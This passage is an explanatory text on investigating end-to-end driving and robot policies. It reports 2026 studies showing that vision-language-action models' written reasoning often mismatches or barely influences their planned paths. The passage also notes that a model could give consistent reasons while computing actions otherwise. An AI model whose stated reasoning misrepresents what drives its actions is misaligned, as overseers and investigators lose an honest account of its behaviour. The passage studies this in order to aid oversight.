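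A single network that turns camera images into motor commands has no record labelled "bicycle". Investigators could still establish the sensor readings, the policy's command, whether a filter changed that command, and what the motors did. If they had the exact weights and any memory the policy carried between steps, they could also rerun the policy on the recorded observations, then remove the bicycle from the images and check whether the command changes.

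Engineers can store a policy's inputs and recompute its activations later. For a policy that starts from random numbers, such as π0.5, they would need to store those numbers too. This takes much less space than storing all the activations of π0.5's action expert, which would take about 18 megabytes for every batch of actions at two bytes per number. However, small differences in rounding between computers might change the recomputed activations.

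### Whether written reasoning matches the movement

Some vision-language-action models generate a sentence describing their next action, such as "slow down for the red light", before producing a movement. These sentences could give investigators a readable record, which an end-to-end network otherwise lacks. Most of the evidence on whether they are accurate comes from driving models that learned mainly from demonstrations, though developers improved some of them with reinforcement learning.

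In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of written reasoning and planned paths from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. They judged a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text described something the camera images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 19 safe ones.

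A driving model's planned path can match its written reasoning without depending on it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for dependence by editing the reasoning and measuring how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path about 3 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 per cent as much, so the presence of reasoning mattered more than its meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras.

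If somebody changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in the image, a good driving model should ignore the text and still stop. A small effect from changing the text therefore isn't necessarily a fault, but it means the original sentence is a poor explanation of why the car stopped.

AutoVLA's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 cases, but editing the text barely changed the path, so a match between the two doesn't show that the path depends on the text. The model also receives driving instructions, which may determine both. Alpamayo 1.5's path went to the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, which looks no better than chance. However, Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a car that moved slightly left on a right-hand bend would count as going right. Yu and colleagues took the lane into account and found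 much better agreement.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model's written reasoning more accurate. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even when a human judge found the reasoning no better, or worse. The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that fitted the scene, the stated decision and the path. This made the reasoning more consistent, but they acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent reasons and still compute its path in some other way.
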